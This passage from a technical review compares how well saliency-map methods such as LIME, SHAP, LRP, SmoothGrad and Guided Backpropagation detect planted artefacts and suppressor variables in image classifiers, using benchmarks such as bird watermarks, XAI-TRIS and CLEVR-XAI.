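Their other proposal, Efficient MPRT, uses entropy instead of similarity. It computes the entropy of a histogram of a map's scores and measures how much that entropy rises when all the network's weights are randomized. The reasoning is that a random network has nothing orderly to explain, so a faithful map of it should be more disordered. Of ten methods tested on four combinations of network and dataset, none was consistently the best. The histogram records how often each score occurs but not where, so the test would not detect a change if the high scores moved from the dog to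 the snow and the mixture of scores stayed the same.

*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (Gupta and Arora, 2019) also alters the maps so that they pass the original test. It computes a map for every class, using gradient times input or LRP, and makes the classes compete for each pixel. A pixel with a positive score for "wolf" stays in the wolf map only if no other class gives it a higher score, and a pixel with a negative score stays only if no other class gives it a lower one. On VGG-19, the maps of the intact network remained readable, while randomising any layer left them almost blank. But with 1,000 classes and random weights, one class has little chance of winning any given pixel, so the competition itself produces a nearly blank map, and the blankness isn't separate evidence of faithfulness.

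The competition also changes what the map explains. If a husky's pointed ears raise the wolf score but raise the husky score more, they disappear from the wolf map, although the wolf score depends on them. The map is then an incomplete explanation of the wolf score, but it comes closer to explaining why the classifier chose "wolf" over the other classes.

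## Planting a known artefact in bird photographs

Scrambling a network's weights can show that a map depends on them, but not that the map highlights the right part of the picture. To test whether it does, Zhou and colleagues trained networks on photographs after choosing which pixels would predict the label.

They chose pairs of bird species that a network easily confuses, such as the common tern and Forster's tern, and collected 1,200 new photographs of each species. They then labelled each photograph "positive" or "negative" at random, so the bird was useless for predicting the label. They altered every positive photograph, for example by adding a watermark, and left the negative ones unchanged. A network that labels unseen photographs correctly must therefore be using the alteration. Each test set had 200 photographs, and the chance of getting at least 190 right by guessing is about 10⁻⁴⁴.

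The alterations imitate accidents that can happen when people collect pictures. Zhou and colleagues blurred the edges of the photograph, darkened its centre, shifted the colours in a band, replaced some pixels in a band with random ones, or printed "IMG" and four digits somewhere inside a fixed rectangle. The classifier was a ResNet-34, a CNN with 34 layers. They explained it with the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and the Gradient SHAP version of SHAP. They did not test Guided Backpropagation or LRP.

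### The share of attribution inside the altered region

If sᵢ is the score that a map gives to pixel i, the share of attribution in a region F is

Attr%(F) = Σ |sᵢ| over the pixels in F / Σ |sᵢ| over all pixels

For the watermark, F is the whole rectangle in which the text can appear. A network might classify a picture as negative because the rectangle contains no text, and a map that highlighted the empty rectangle would then be correct. If positive pictures had a watermark at the top and negative ones had it at the bottom, F would have to include both edges, because the network could recognise a negative picture by the missing watermark at the top.

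A perfect map puts all of its attribution inside the region, a share of 1, however large the region is. A random map gives every pixel the same score on average, so its share is about equal to the fraction of the picture that the region covers. A share of 0.4 would therefore be no better than chance for a blur that covers 40 per cent of the photograph, but much better than chance for a small watermark.

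### No method came close to 1

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks, each on a random pair of similar species and a random alteration, and compared the methods only on the 70 per cent of networks that exceeded 95 per cent accuracy. No method consistently came near the ideal of placing all its attribution in the regions that could help to predict the label. Gradient SHAP did best, with an average of 69 per cent of its attribution in these regions, which covered an average of 40 per cent of the picture. The average pixel inside them therefore got about 3.3 times as much credit as the average pixel outside. That is clearly better than chance, but 31 per cent of the attribution still went to parts of the picture that couldn't help to predict the label.

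The ideal of 1 is slightly too strict, because accuracy depends only on the predicted label, while the maps explain the score. Suppose a watermark adds 10 to the positive score, the plumage adds or subtracts up to 3, and the network classifies a picture as positive when the score is above 5. The score is then between 7 and 13 with a watermark and between −3 and 3 without one, so the network always classifies correctly. Yet a faithful map could give the plumage up to 3/13 of the credit, or 23 per cent. Zhou and colleagues allow for distractions that cause errors, which can affect at most 5 per cent of the pictures, but not for influences too weak to change the predicted label. Such influences are probably small, because learning them would help the network little when the labels are random, but some of the 31 per cent may still have been correct.

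The results also varied with the type of alteration. Zhou and colleagues conclude that even SHAP is hard to trust on ordinary data, because a user looking for an unknown artefact can't tell whether it is one of the types that SHAP detects well.

### A missing watermark is harder to show

The maps often detected a watermark better when it was present than when it was absent. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network learns to find the watermark and predicts "negative" unless it finds one. LIME can hide a watermark by filling in its superpixels, but it can't create one in a picture that has none. Gradients have a similar problem because a unit that detects watermarks is inactive when there is nothing to detect, so it passes no gradient back to the empty rectangle.

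Gradient SHAP may have had an advantage here. Zhou and colleagues used the entire test set as its background pictures, and about half of those were marked, so the method compared each unmarked picture with many marked ones. They did not test whether this explains Gradient SHAP's better result.

The difficulty matters in practice because a network can rely on an artefact's absence as much as on its presence. If it calls an X-ray healthy because the cancer centre's timestamp is missing, a map that highlights the lungs would give the doctor a false reason for the diagnosis.

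Zhou and colleagues also made maps at intermediate stages of training. A network must rely more on the alteration as its accuracy rises, so the share should rise too. Gradient SHAP showed the most consistent increase, but only for watermarks. For other combinations of method and alteration, the trend was slight or erratic.

They trained another 100 networks to test whether the visibility of the artefact matters. Within each group of five networks, the altered region stayed the same while the alteration became more conspicuous. The watermark's font size, for example, went from 7 to 15 pixels, and the proportion of random pixels from 2 to 10 per cent. An ideal map would have the same share throughout, because each network depends on its artefact. Gradient SHAP's share increased with the size of the watermark, and no other combination showed a consistent increase. This pattern is unhelpful to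 users, who might notice a large watermark without any map and need the most help with a small one.

### When the bird also predicts the label

Artefacts in real data are rarely the only clue to the label. To imitate this, Zhou and colleagues kept each original label with probability r and reversed it otherwise. With r = 0.8, a network that uses only the bird has an expected accuracy of at most 80 per cent. As r increases, the network can rely more on the bird, and the artefact's share of the map may fall.

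Shapley values give a limit on how far it may fall. We can treat the artefact region M and the rest of the picture O as two players, with the network's accuracy a as the payoff. The value of M is the average of what it adds on its own and what it adds to O:

v(M) = ½·[a(M) − a(nothing)] + ½·[a(M and O) − a(O)]

With no information, the accuracy is 0.5. With the whole picture, it is p. The artefact reveals the label perfectly, so Zhou and colleagues set a(M) to p as well. The bird alone gives at most r. Therefore

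v(M) ≥ ½·(p − 0.5 + p − r) = ½·(2p − r − 0.5)

The values of M and O add up to p − 0.5. Dividing by this total gives the minimum share that the artefact should receive, (2p − r − 0.5)/(2p − 1). For a perfect network, p = 1 and this minimum is 1.5 − r, which is 100 per cent at r = 0.5, 70 per cent at r = 0.8 and 50 per cent at r = 1.

In 120 further networks, all more than 95 per cent accurate, Gradient SHAP's share for watermarks fell clearly as r increased. The plain gradient also followed the predicted range, but only for watermarked pictures. Neither method showed this pattern for the other alterations, although SHAP is supposed to approximate Shapley values.

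The limit is convincing when r is close to 0.5 but not when it is close to 1. At r = 1, a network could distinguish a tern from a crow by the bird alone and never use the watermark. A faithful map would then give the watermark no credit, but the formula would still assign it at least half. This happens because the formula assumes that a(M) equals p, which is based on what the watermark reveals about the label rather than how the network uses it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption comes from applying the definition mechanically, and leave open whether it is reasonable. The formula also divides accuracy measured over many pictures, whereas SHAP divides the output for one picture.

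### Two maps that did expose an artefact

The best-known success of a heat map involved photographs of horses in PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 images. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) used LRP to compare a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that feeds summary statistics of many small image patches to a linear model. The two recognised horses almost equally well, with average precision of 81.6 per cent for the network and 80.5 per cent for the Fisher vector classifier.

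The LRP map for the neural network highlighted the horse and its rider, while the map for the Fisher vector classifier highlighted a copyright tag in the lower left corner. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) report in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* that about a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, which nobody had noticed in years of using the benchmark. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the neural network's prediction was virtually unchanged. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse.

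These edits are better evidence than the map because they show how changing the tag affects the classifier's answer. LRP was useful for choosing which part of the picture to edit. This classifier was not a neural network, so the example is weak evidence of how well LRP finds shortcuts in a CNN.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people could recognise an artefact from LIME maps. They trained the wolf and husky classifier on only 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, and the two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without it. The students answered the same questions before and after seeing the LIME maps:

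| | Before the maps | After the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The maps clearly helped, although nearly half the students had already suspected the background and the two errors were a strong hint. Ribeiro and colleagues had no group that answered twice without seeing maps, so some of the change may have come from thinking about the question again. The students also saw no maps from a classifier that didn't rely on snow, so we can't tell whether LIME would have highlighted the snow anyway.

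### All five methods on birds and bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested all five methods on the same artefact, which few studies have done. They pasted birds onto a picture of the sky and dogs onto a bamboo forest, and trained a CNN to tell birds from dogs. The network then distinguished empty skies from empty bamboo forests with 97 per cent accuracy, so it had learnt to recognise the backgrounds.

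The structural similarity index (SSIM) measured how closely each map matched two masks. The plain mask assigns all importance to the background and none to the animal. The weighted mask multiplies the plain mask by the map the same method produces for the background without an animal.

| Method | SSIM with plain mask | SSIM with weighted mask |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| SmoothGrad, squared | 0.06 | 0.89 |
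| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| LRP, composite with flat rule | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.58 | 0.78 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can reveal a misleading background. But Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it was accurate on the animals alone, on the backgrounds alone and on the two together. The network may therefore have used both, and a map that credits only the background would then be wrong. The 97 per cent accuracy on empty scenes shows that the background was sufficient, but it doesn't show that the animal was irrelevant. Zhou and colleagues add that a background with the dog cut out still contains the dog's outline.

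The scores also depend heavily on the mask. Squaring SmoothGrad's values leaves the order of their magnitudes unchanged, but the score on the plain mask falls from 0.63 to 0.06. This is probably because most of the squared values are close to zero while the mask is evenly bright. The weighted mask removes this problem, but a method scores higher on it by drawing the background the same way with and without the animal, which an edge detector would also do. The table therefore supports the conclusion that all five methods give the background some credit, but it doesn't show which does so most accurately.

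### Maps that highlight an artefact the network does not use

A map can highlight a planted artefact just because the artefact is conspicuous. To rule this out, an experimenter needs a second network that doesn't rely on the artefact. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained such networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. In one version of each dataset, a tag appeared only in pictures of a single class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

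They checked each network by adding the tag to pictures of other classes. A network counted as reliant if this changed its answer to the tagged class in more than 85 per cent of cases, and as normal if it did so in fewer than 10 per cent. They then gave tagged pictures to both kinds of network and compared the resulting maps with a mask that highlights only the tag. These are the SSIM scores for the two of our five methods that the study included:

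| Pictures | SmoothGrad, reliant network | SmoothGrad, normal network | Guided Backpropagation, reliant network | Guided Backpropagation, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Knees | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Dogs | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On knee and dog images, SmoothGrad's maps resembled the mask almost as much for a network that hardly reacted to the tag as for one that depended on it, so a user who saw the tag highlighted could not have told which network was faulty. Adebayo and colleagues consider Guided Backpropagation more prone to false alarms because its scores for normal networks are higher. However, its scores also differ more between reliant and normal networks, and a user would need that difference to tell them apart. Its maps have dark backgrounds, as the mask does, which probably raises the scores for both kinds of network.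 The tag may also have changed a normal network's output score without changing its answer, so some of the credit the maps give the tag could be faithful.

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of comparison with pictures of cats and dogs. They trained some CNNs with a translucent watermark on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, some with the watermark on half of each, and some with no watermarks. The first group learned the shortcut. These networks ranked a random dog picture above a random cat picture 92 per cent of the time on data similar to their training data, but only 79 per cent when the watermark was equally common on both animals.

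They then made maps of test pictures with and without the watermark, using Gradient SHAP, two versions of LRP and two other methods, but not SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation or LIME. They divided the average pixel importance in the watermark's area by the average for the whole picture. This ratio was about 1 without a watermark and about 2 with one, regardless of how the network had been trained. For networks from the first two groups, the presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 67 to 70 per cent of the variation in this ratio with Gradient SHAP and LRP. Whether the watermark had been informative during training explained 2 or 3 per cent.

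On the same scale, Gradient SHAP's average result in the bird experiment was 0.69/0.40, or about 1.7. The regions are too different for a direct comparison, but a value well above 1 is not enough to show that a network relies on an artefact. The better evidence from the experiment is that SHAP's share for watermarks increased as the networks learnt to use them.

Clark and colleagues also retrained the networks on the same pictures with inverted colour values, so that bright pixels had low numbers and dark pixels had high ones. The networks were about as accurate as before, but the bright watermark usually lowered the importance of its area with Gradient SHAP and epsilon LRP, while still raising it with alpha-beta LRP. The reversal makes sense for methods that multiply by the pixel value or its difference from a baseline.

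Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps depend far more on how conspicuous a feature is than on what the network has learnt, which is a stronger claim than their measurements support. The networks trained without watermarks performed worse on watermarked pictures, so the watermark did affect their scores, and a faithful map could highlight it. A network trained with watermarks on both animals may also use the watermark's pixels to correct for the fur underneath, as Clark and colleagues point out. The experiment shows that a highlighted watermark is poor evidence of a shortcut, but it doesn't show that highlighting it was unfaithful. It also covers only one type of CNN and only default settings.

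The paper uses the same LRP settings as Lapuschkin and colleagues and argues that the horse tag might have stood out even if the classifier had not relied on it. The edits by Lapuschkin and colleagues weaken this objection most, because they confirmed that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag. When applied to the neural network, LRP also highlighted the rider and horse, not the tag, although Lapuschkin and colleagues used different propagation rules for the two classifiers.

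*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) similarly criticises tests that give a map credit for marking the "correct" region whether or not the model used it, though its experiments use tabular data, not images. The random labels in the bird experiment largely answer this criticism, because an accurate network has to use the altered region. Zhou and colleagues recommend a similar test before any real analysis, in which developers train a network that must use a known feature and check that the planned method highlights it. Given the false alarms, developers could also train a network on data where the feature doesn't help predict the label, and check that the method doesn't highlight the feature.

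### Artefacts that nobody suspects

A dry run only covers artefacts that the developer has thought of. Adebayo and colleagues therefore also made maps of pictures without the tag, as a user who had never heard of the tag might. They compared the maps of networks that relied on the tag with those of normal networks. They treated high similarity as a bad sign, since the user could not then tell from the maps that a network relied on the tag. For the hand X-rays, the structural similarity (SSIM) was 0.75 with Guided Backpropagation and 0.39 with SmoothGrad.

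The lower figure doesn't show that SmoothGrad would reveal the problem, because noise lowers the SSIM and two normal networks might also produce different maps. The test needed a comparison between two normal networks. A user would usually have only one network, and its map of an untagged picture has no tag to highlight. When the artefact was a blurred background, all the methods performed poorly even on pictures that contained it.

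In the same study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a classifier that relied on an artefact, the median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, so the maps made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the classifier. The median with the maps was still 3 when the experimenters had warned participants about possible artefacts.

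*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective*, arguing that some explanations may be effective for unknown artefacts. It also proposes a score that can compare different kinds of explanations.

Looking at many maps together can reveal an artefact that individual maps don't. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped LRP maps by similarity and inspected the groups, which they call spectral relevance analysis. They found that the Fisher vector classifier recognised horses in four ways, using the animal and rider, the hurdles of a show-jumping course, the tag in upright pictures, or the tag in wide pictures. They also found a fault in the neural network that they had missed when inspecting its maps for all 20 classes by eye. The network needed square pictures, so the software had padded the borders by repeating the outermost pixels. Around aeroplanes this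 usually produced plain blue strips, and the network had learnt to use them. Changing the padding strongly affected its output.

*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) warns that a saliency map may not reveal a shortcut in every picture, even if the network uses it consistently. It summarises the maps by the objects and regions they highlight. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* traces a prediction back to regions of particular training pictures, and reports finding planted patches that conventional maps miss.

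If a method highlights every conspicuous tag, however, the same false alarm will appear in every map, and summarising the maps won't remove it. Comparing networks can help filter it out. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) divides the pictures into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance for each of three models, and uses a statistical test to compare the rankings over the whole dataset.

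## Synthetic images with a known answer

Zhou and colleagues chose which alteration would predict the label of a bird photograph, but they could not control the rest of the picture. A researcher who generates the whole image knows how every pixel relates to the class. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) generated such images for *XAI-TRIS*, a test with tetrominoes, the four-block shapes in Tetris. They compared sixteen explanation methods against edge filters and random noise, which don't involve a classifier.

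### Shapes on three backgrounds

Each image is 64 by 64 grey pixels and usually adds a shape to a background:

image = α · shape + (1 − α) · background

The shape is a slightly blurred T or L, and α controls how strongly it shows. The background is independent noise, smooth noise in which neighbouring pixels have similar values, or a grey ImageNet photograph. There are four problems:

| Problem | What separates the classes | Pixels that should get credit |
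|---|---|---|
| Linear | T at top left, or L at bottom right | Both positions |
| Multiplicative | The same, but the shape scales the background instead of adding to it | Both positions |
| Moved and rotated | T or L, anywhere and in any of four orientations | The shape |
| XOR | Both shapes present, with the same sign in one class and opposite signs in the other | Both shapes |

In the first two problems, both positions count because a missing T is as informative as a visible L. In the XOR problem, neither shape alone predicts the class, since the T is bright in half the images of each class.

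The classifiers were a linear model (for the linear problem only), a fully connected network and a CNN with four convolutional layers. Clark and colleagues generated 40,000 images for each combination of problem and background and chose α so that average accuracy was at least 80 per cent. The resulting averages ranged from 86 to 100 per cent.

One of their scores, importance mass accuracy, is the share of attribution on the correct pixels, as in the bird experiment. A random map would score about 12.5 per cent when two shapes count as correct, and 1.6 per cent in the moved-and-rotated problem, which uses one smaller shape. Blurring raises both figures a little. The score doesn't penalise a map for leaving out half the shape, because the classifier may have needed only the other half. Another score uses the earth mover's distance, which is how far the attribution would have to move to reach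 the correct pixels. A map with all its attribution nine pixels from the correct ones gets a mass accuracy of 0 but about 0.9 out of 1 on the distance score.

### When an edge filter does as well

The main results cover LIME, LRP, SHAP (as Gradient SHAP) and Integrated Gradients, mostly with default settings. Clark and colleagues conclude that popular methods often did not perform significantly better than random maps and edge filters, and that these methods assigned importance to background pixels with no statistical relation to the class. The maps for the same problem also differed greatly between classifiers of different designs. This isn't necessarily a fault, since two classifiers can use different pixels to solve the same problem.

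Default settings might have worsened the methods' results. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, repeated the test with settings tuned using the known answer, which ordinary users don't have. They included LIME, Gradient SHAP and Guided Backpropagation, but not SmoothGrad or LRP. The edge filters still did better than all three when the shapes moved and rotated on smooth noise. Edge filters suit that case because the shape has sharp edges and the background has none. They were not competitive in the other test conditions.

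Gjølbye and colleagues also tested the methods on brain scans with artificial lesions, using a CNN that distinguished round lesions from irregular ones with over 90 per cent accuracy. The table shows the average share of credit inside the lesions, both for the whole map and for its strongest values alone (above 0.9 on a scale that ends at 1). PatternLocal is their own method.

| Map | Whole map | Strongest values only |
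|---|---|---|
| Gradient SHAP | 10% | 45% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 7% | 20% |
| LIME, superpixels | 3% | 2% |
| PatternLocal, superpixels | 3% | 17% |
| Sobel edge filter | 5% | 0% |
| Laplace edge filter | 4% | 0% |

Gradient SHAP clearly beat the edge filters, although 90 per cent of its credit still fell outside the lesions. Its average of 45 per cent for the strongest values comes from very uneven results, with a standard deviation of 42 points. Guided Backpropagation scored almost identically to the plain gradient. LIME did worse than the edge filters when scored over the whole map, partly because a superpixel that contains a small lesion also contains healthy tissue.

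### Pixels that help without being informative

Much of the false credit in XAI-TRIS arises because classifiers can use pixels outside the shape to cancel noise inside it. On smooth noise, a pixel just outside the shape has nearly the same noise as one just inside, so a classifier can subtract one from the other to isolate the shape. The accuracy figures suggest that the classifiers did this. The linear model reached 89.7 per cent on independent noise with α at 0.03, but 100 per cent on smooth noise with α at 0.02, although the shape was fainter.

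Background pixels of this kind are suppressor variables. They have no statistical relation to the class, but they help a classifier remove noise from pixels that are related to it. *XAI-TRIS* gives the example of a classifier that uses part of the background to estimate the general lighting and correct the brightness of the object.

Two pixels are enough to show the effect. Pixel 1 contains a signal plus noise, and pixel 2 contains only the same noise. The signal is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the noise has mean zero and standard deviation 3. Pixel 2 alone gives no information about the class. Pixel 1 alone would allow about 63 per cent accuracy if the noise is normally distributed. Subtracting pixel 2 from pixel 1 removes the noise and leaves the signal, so this difference always identifies the class.

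With a signal of 1 and noise of 3, the pixels are 4 and 3, and their contributions to the score are 4 and −3. With noise of −3, the pixels are −2 and −3 and the contributions are −2 and 3. The score is 1 in both cases, but the maps differ:

| Method, with a baseline of zero where one is needed | Noise 3 | Noise −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
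| LRP basic rule, LIME, exact SHAP | (4, −3) | (−2, 3) |
| LRP z-plus rule | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

When the noise is −3, LIME, SHAP and basic LRP treat pixel 2 as evidence for the class and pixel 1 as evidence against it. The z-plus rule assigns all the relevance to pixel 2. A viewer who used these maps to find what distinguishes the classes would wrongly choose pixel 2 over pixel 1.

### Is the credit a mistake?

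Clark and colleagues count any credit for pixel 2 as a false positive, because they require an important feature to have a statistical association with the class or to belong to the class pattern by construction. Gjølbye and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts epilepsy from seizure activity in one brain region, but may also use a sensor over an unaffected region to cancel noise. A doctor who saw both regions highlighted could wrongly suspect the unaffected one.

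The opposing view is that pixel 2 belongs on the map. It follows from a distinction that Gevaert and colleagues draw between model-centric attribution, which measures how much a feature matters to a particular model, and data-centric attribution, which measures how informative the feature is regardless of the model. Their own study is model-centric, and under that aim a map without pixel 2 would be incomplete, because setting the pixel to zero in the first case changes the score from 1 to 4. The two-pixel classifier is also a counterexample to their claim that a model which uses generally uninformative features is overfitting, because no other rule could do better.

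Both sides can accept the same arithmetic because they want to learn different things from the map. If the map is meant to show what the classifier's score depends on, crediting a suppressor is correct, and XAI-TRIS gives lower scores to some faithful maps on smooth backgrounds. This objection is much weaker for independent noise, where a pixel outside the shape gives no information about the noise inside it. A network could still have learnt accidental weights for that background, and a faithful map would show them.

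The distinction matters to a developer who finds a watermark highlighted. If the network uses the watermark only to correct for the fur underneath, retraining it to ignore the watermark would be unnecessary and could make it less accurate, as Clark and colleagues note in *Feature salience* (2026). A network that treats the watermark as a sign of "dog" does need correcting, but its map looks the same. As a remedy, Clark and colleagues mention combining the model's results with a separate statistical test of whether each feature is related to the class. In the two-pixel example, this test would show that pixel 2 is used but uninformative. The test is harder to apply to photographs, where the same pixel shows an ear in one picture and the sky in the next.

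### Removing suppressors from the map

PatternLocal tries to build that test into the map. It extends Pattern, an earlier method for linear models that replaces each weight with the covariance between the pixel and the model's score. In the two-pixel example, the score equals the signal, so its covariance with pixel 1 is the signal's variance, 1, and its covariance with pixel 2 is 0. The map is therefore (1, 0) regardless of the noise.

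PatternLocal first fits a linear model around the picture, as LIME does. It then weights the training images by how closely they resemble the picture, and measures how each pixel or patch varies with the linear model's output. Gjølbye and colleagues give a proof that this removes the suppressor in a small XOR problem. The proof assumes that signal and noise remain independent under the weighting, which is only approximately true, and only when the weighting is broad. In the two-pixel example, with a normally distributed signal of variance 1 and a bell-shaped weighting of width 10, pixel 2 gets 8 per cent as much credit as pixel 1. At a width of 1 it gets 90 per cent, and the map is nearly the gradient again.

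PatternLocal did work in Gjølbye and colleagues' experiments on tetrominoes. When they gradually replaced independent noise with smooth noise in small XOR images, every other method got worse, while PatternLocal stayed stable. Only the type of noise changed, so this is good evidence that suppressors cause much of the false credit in XAI-TRIS. The brain scans support PatternLocal less clearly. On the whole map it was at most slightly better than LIME, and it took the lead only on the distance score, after the experimenters kept only the strongest values. PatternLocal also needs training images in which the same position means the same thing, as in standardised medical scans, and Gjølbye and colleagues warn that natural images may not meet this requirement.

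### Do suppressors explain false credit in photographs?

The watermark experiment in *Feature salience* can test whether suppression is the main cause. If it were, networks trained with the watermark equally often on cats and dogs would have learnt to subtract it, and the watermark should receive more credit in them than in networks trained without it. Clark and colleagues found that it received more credit in the networks trained without it. This difference in training explained 13 per cent of the variation with Gradient SHAP and 10 to 17 per cent with the two versions of LRP. An unfamiliar, conspicuous mark therefore received credit without any learnt suppression.

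In a companion experiment, Clark and colleagues changed the brightness of whole photographs of animals and vehicles. The networks received hue, lightness and saturation as separate channels. For one group of networks, the researchers darkened half the animal photographs and brightened half the vehicle photographs. These networks ranked a random pair of animal and vehicle pictures correctly 97 per cent of the time on similar data, but only 64 per cent of the time when dark and bright pictures were equally common in both classes, so they relied on lightness.

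Dark pictures were as informative to the networks as bright ones. Yet with Gradient SHAP and both versions of LRP, the lightness channel's share of the credit rose in brightened pictures and fell in darkened ones, including for networks trained without any manipulation. This is expected of methods that multiply by the input value, because a dark pixel has less lightness to contribute. The numbers may be right as contributions relative to black, but a user could easily conclude that the network relied less on lightness in the dark pictures.

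Clark and colleagues argue that a benchmark with planted answers makes the methods look better than they are if its informative features stand out visually, and they call for features that blend into the background. The edge filters' success on the tetrominoes on smooth noise shows that those images have this weakness too.

### Questions about rendered objects

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, by Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), rates some of the same methods much more favourably. It covers SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation and LRP, but not LIME or SHAP. Samek is one of the inventors of LRP.

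The images show three to ten computer-rendered objects on a grey surface, and the network answers a question about them, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" For simple questions, only one object matters, so the map should highlight that object. The network answered 98.2 per cent of the 39,761 simple questions correctly. The table gives the average share of credit for correct answers. The last column covers only target objects larger than 1,000 pixels, or 6 per cent of the picture.

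| Method | On the target object | On any object | On the target, if large |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 85% | 96% | 91% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71% | 97% | 80% |
| SmoothGrad | 60% | 73% | 80% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 58% | 72% | 76% |
| Plain gradient | 49% | 66% | 82% |

LRP put the most credit on the target object, while Integrated Gradients put slightly more than the others on objects in general. The order of the other methods depended on the size of the target. The plain gradient, for example, ranked last of the five across all target sizes combined but second for large targets. On more complex questions, Guided Backpropagation put 65 per cent of its credit on the objects the question singled out, and SmoothGrad put 49 per cent there.

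To check the assumption that the network relies on the target object, Arras and colleagues repeated the test with questions about colour, which the network can answer only from that object. The scores hardly changed. The outlines leave out shadows, which the network could have used to recognise shapes, so a little of the credit assigned outside the objects may be correct.

As in the PatternLocal study, the experimenters chose each method's settings using the known answer. SmoothGrad needed 300 noisy copies and 5 per cent noise to reach its score. With at least 10 per cent noise and no more than 100 copies, which is closer to what its inventors recommend, it would have lost at least 10 points and been little better than the plain gradient. Integrated Gradients scored 71 per cent with the chosen baseline and 27 per cent with a black one. The chosen baseline was close to the grey of the background,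 so background pixels got almost no credit, however the network used them. The 97 per cent that Integrated Gradients scored on objects is therefore partly due to the choice of baseline.

The best version of LRP used the z-plus rule in every hidden layer, a rule that Sixt and colleagues found almost insensitive to the class. Arras and colleagues suggest that this insensitivity may become serious only in networks much deeper than their 12-layer network. The result may also be due to the question, which enters the network together with the image features and changes which units become active. A different question therefore changes the map even if the backward pass ignores the class. The test explained only the answer the network gave, so it didn't show whether z-plus LRP can tell two answers apart. Comparing the maps for "metal" and "rubber" on the same question would have shown this.

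The same applies to Guided Backpropagation, whose good result therefore doesn't refute the scrambling tests, although Arras and colleagues imply that it does.

### Birds with removable parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) designed *FunnyBirds* to measure which parts of a bird the network uses to classify it. The dataset has 50,500 rendered images of 50 invented species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail, and with random objects in the background. To measure how much the beak matters, they render the same bird without it and record how far the class score drops. The training images include birds with missing parts, so a beakless bird isn't an unusual input, as an image with the grey or black patches used in LIME and SHAP can be.

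They then add up a map's credit within each part and test whether the totals correlate with the measured drops. By this standard, a suppressor would count as important because removing it changes the score. Hesse and colleagues state that the measurement assumes a simplified model that handles each part separately, which real networks may not do. If either the beak or the tail is enough to identify a species, removing only one may change nothing, and a map that credits both would look wrong.

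A separate check for this case lists every set of parts that is sufficient to identify the species, and compares the parts a map highlights with whichever set matches best. If a network recognises a bird from its tail and wings alone, the map then doesn't look incomplete for highlighting only those parts. Further checks keep or remove the highlighted parts to see whether the prediction changes, and compare maps for different species. In all, Hesse and colleagues evaluated 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods, including networks designed to explain themselves.

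### From drawn pictures to photographs

*FunnyBirds* gives some direct evidence that realism matters little. Hesse and colleagues tried real photographs as backgrounds and textured body parts, and their analysis was largely unaffected because the networks learnt to ignore the additions. But this finding comes from one task, in which the background never helps predict the class. In ordinary photographs snow often predicts a wolf, so training doesn't teach a network to ignore it.

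Other results suggest that rankings don't transfer reliably. The edge filters that did well on moving tetrominoes found almost nothing in the brain scans, where lesions have soft boundaries. Applying z-plus to all hidden layers was the best form of LRP for rendered objects, while Kohlbrenner and colleagues got better localisation on photographs with a composite of several rules. Gevaert and colleagues compared methods on eight datasets and found that results on one did not necessarily hold on another. For example, Deep SHAP did not always beat DeepLIFT, which takes less compute. They recommend running a new comparison for each use.

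The two-pixel example applies to real photographs better than any ranking of the methods does, because it depends only on subtraction and not on how the picture looks. Whenever a classifier uses one part of a photograph to correct another, a map of what it uses can highlight a region that contains no information about the class. It is harder to establish how often networks do this, since nobody can list the suppressors in a real photograph.

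## Grids of four photographs

*Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2021) describes a test that uses ordinary photographs instead of synthetic images and needs no object outlines. The researchers joined nine photographs of different classes into a 3 × 3 grid and made a map for each class. The map for "wolf" should highlight the photograph of the wolf. Rao and colleagues used 2 × 2 grids in a larger comparison that includes Guided Backpropagation, LRP and, in a limited way, SmoothGrad, but not LIME or SHAP.

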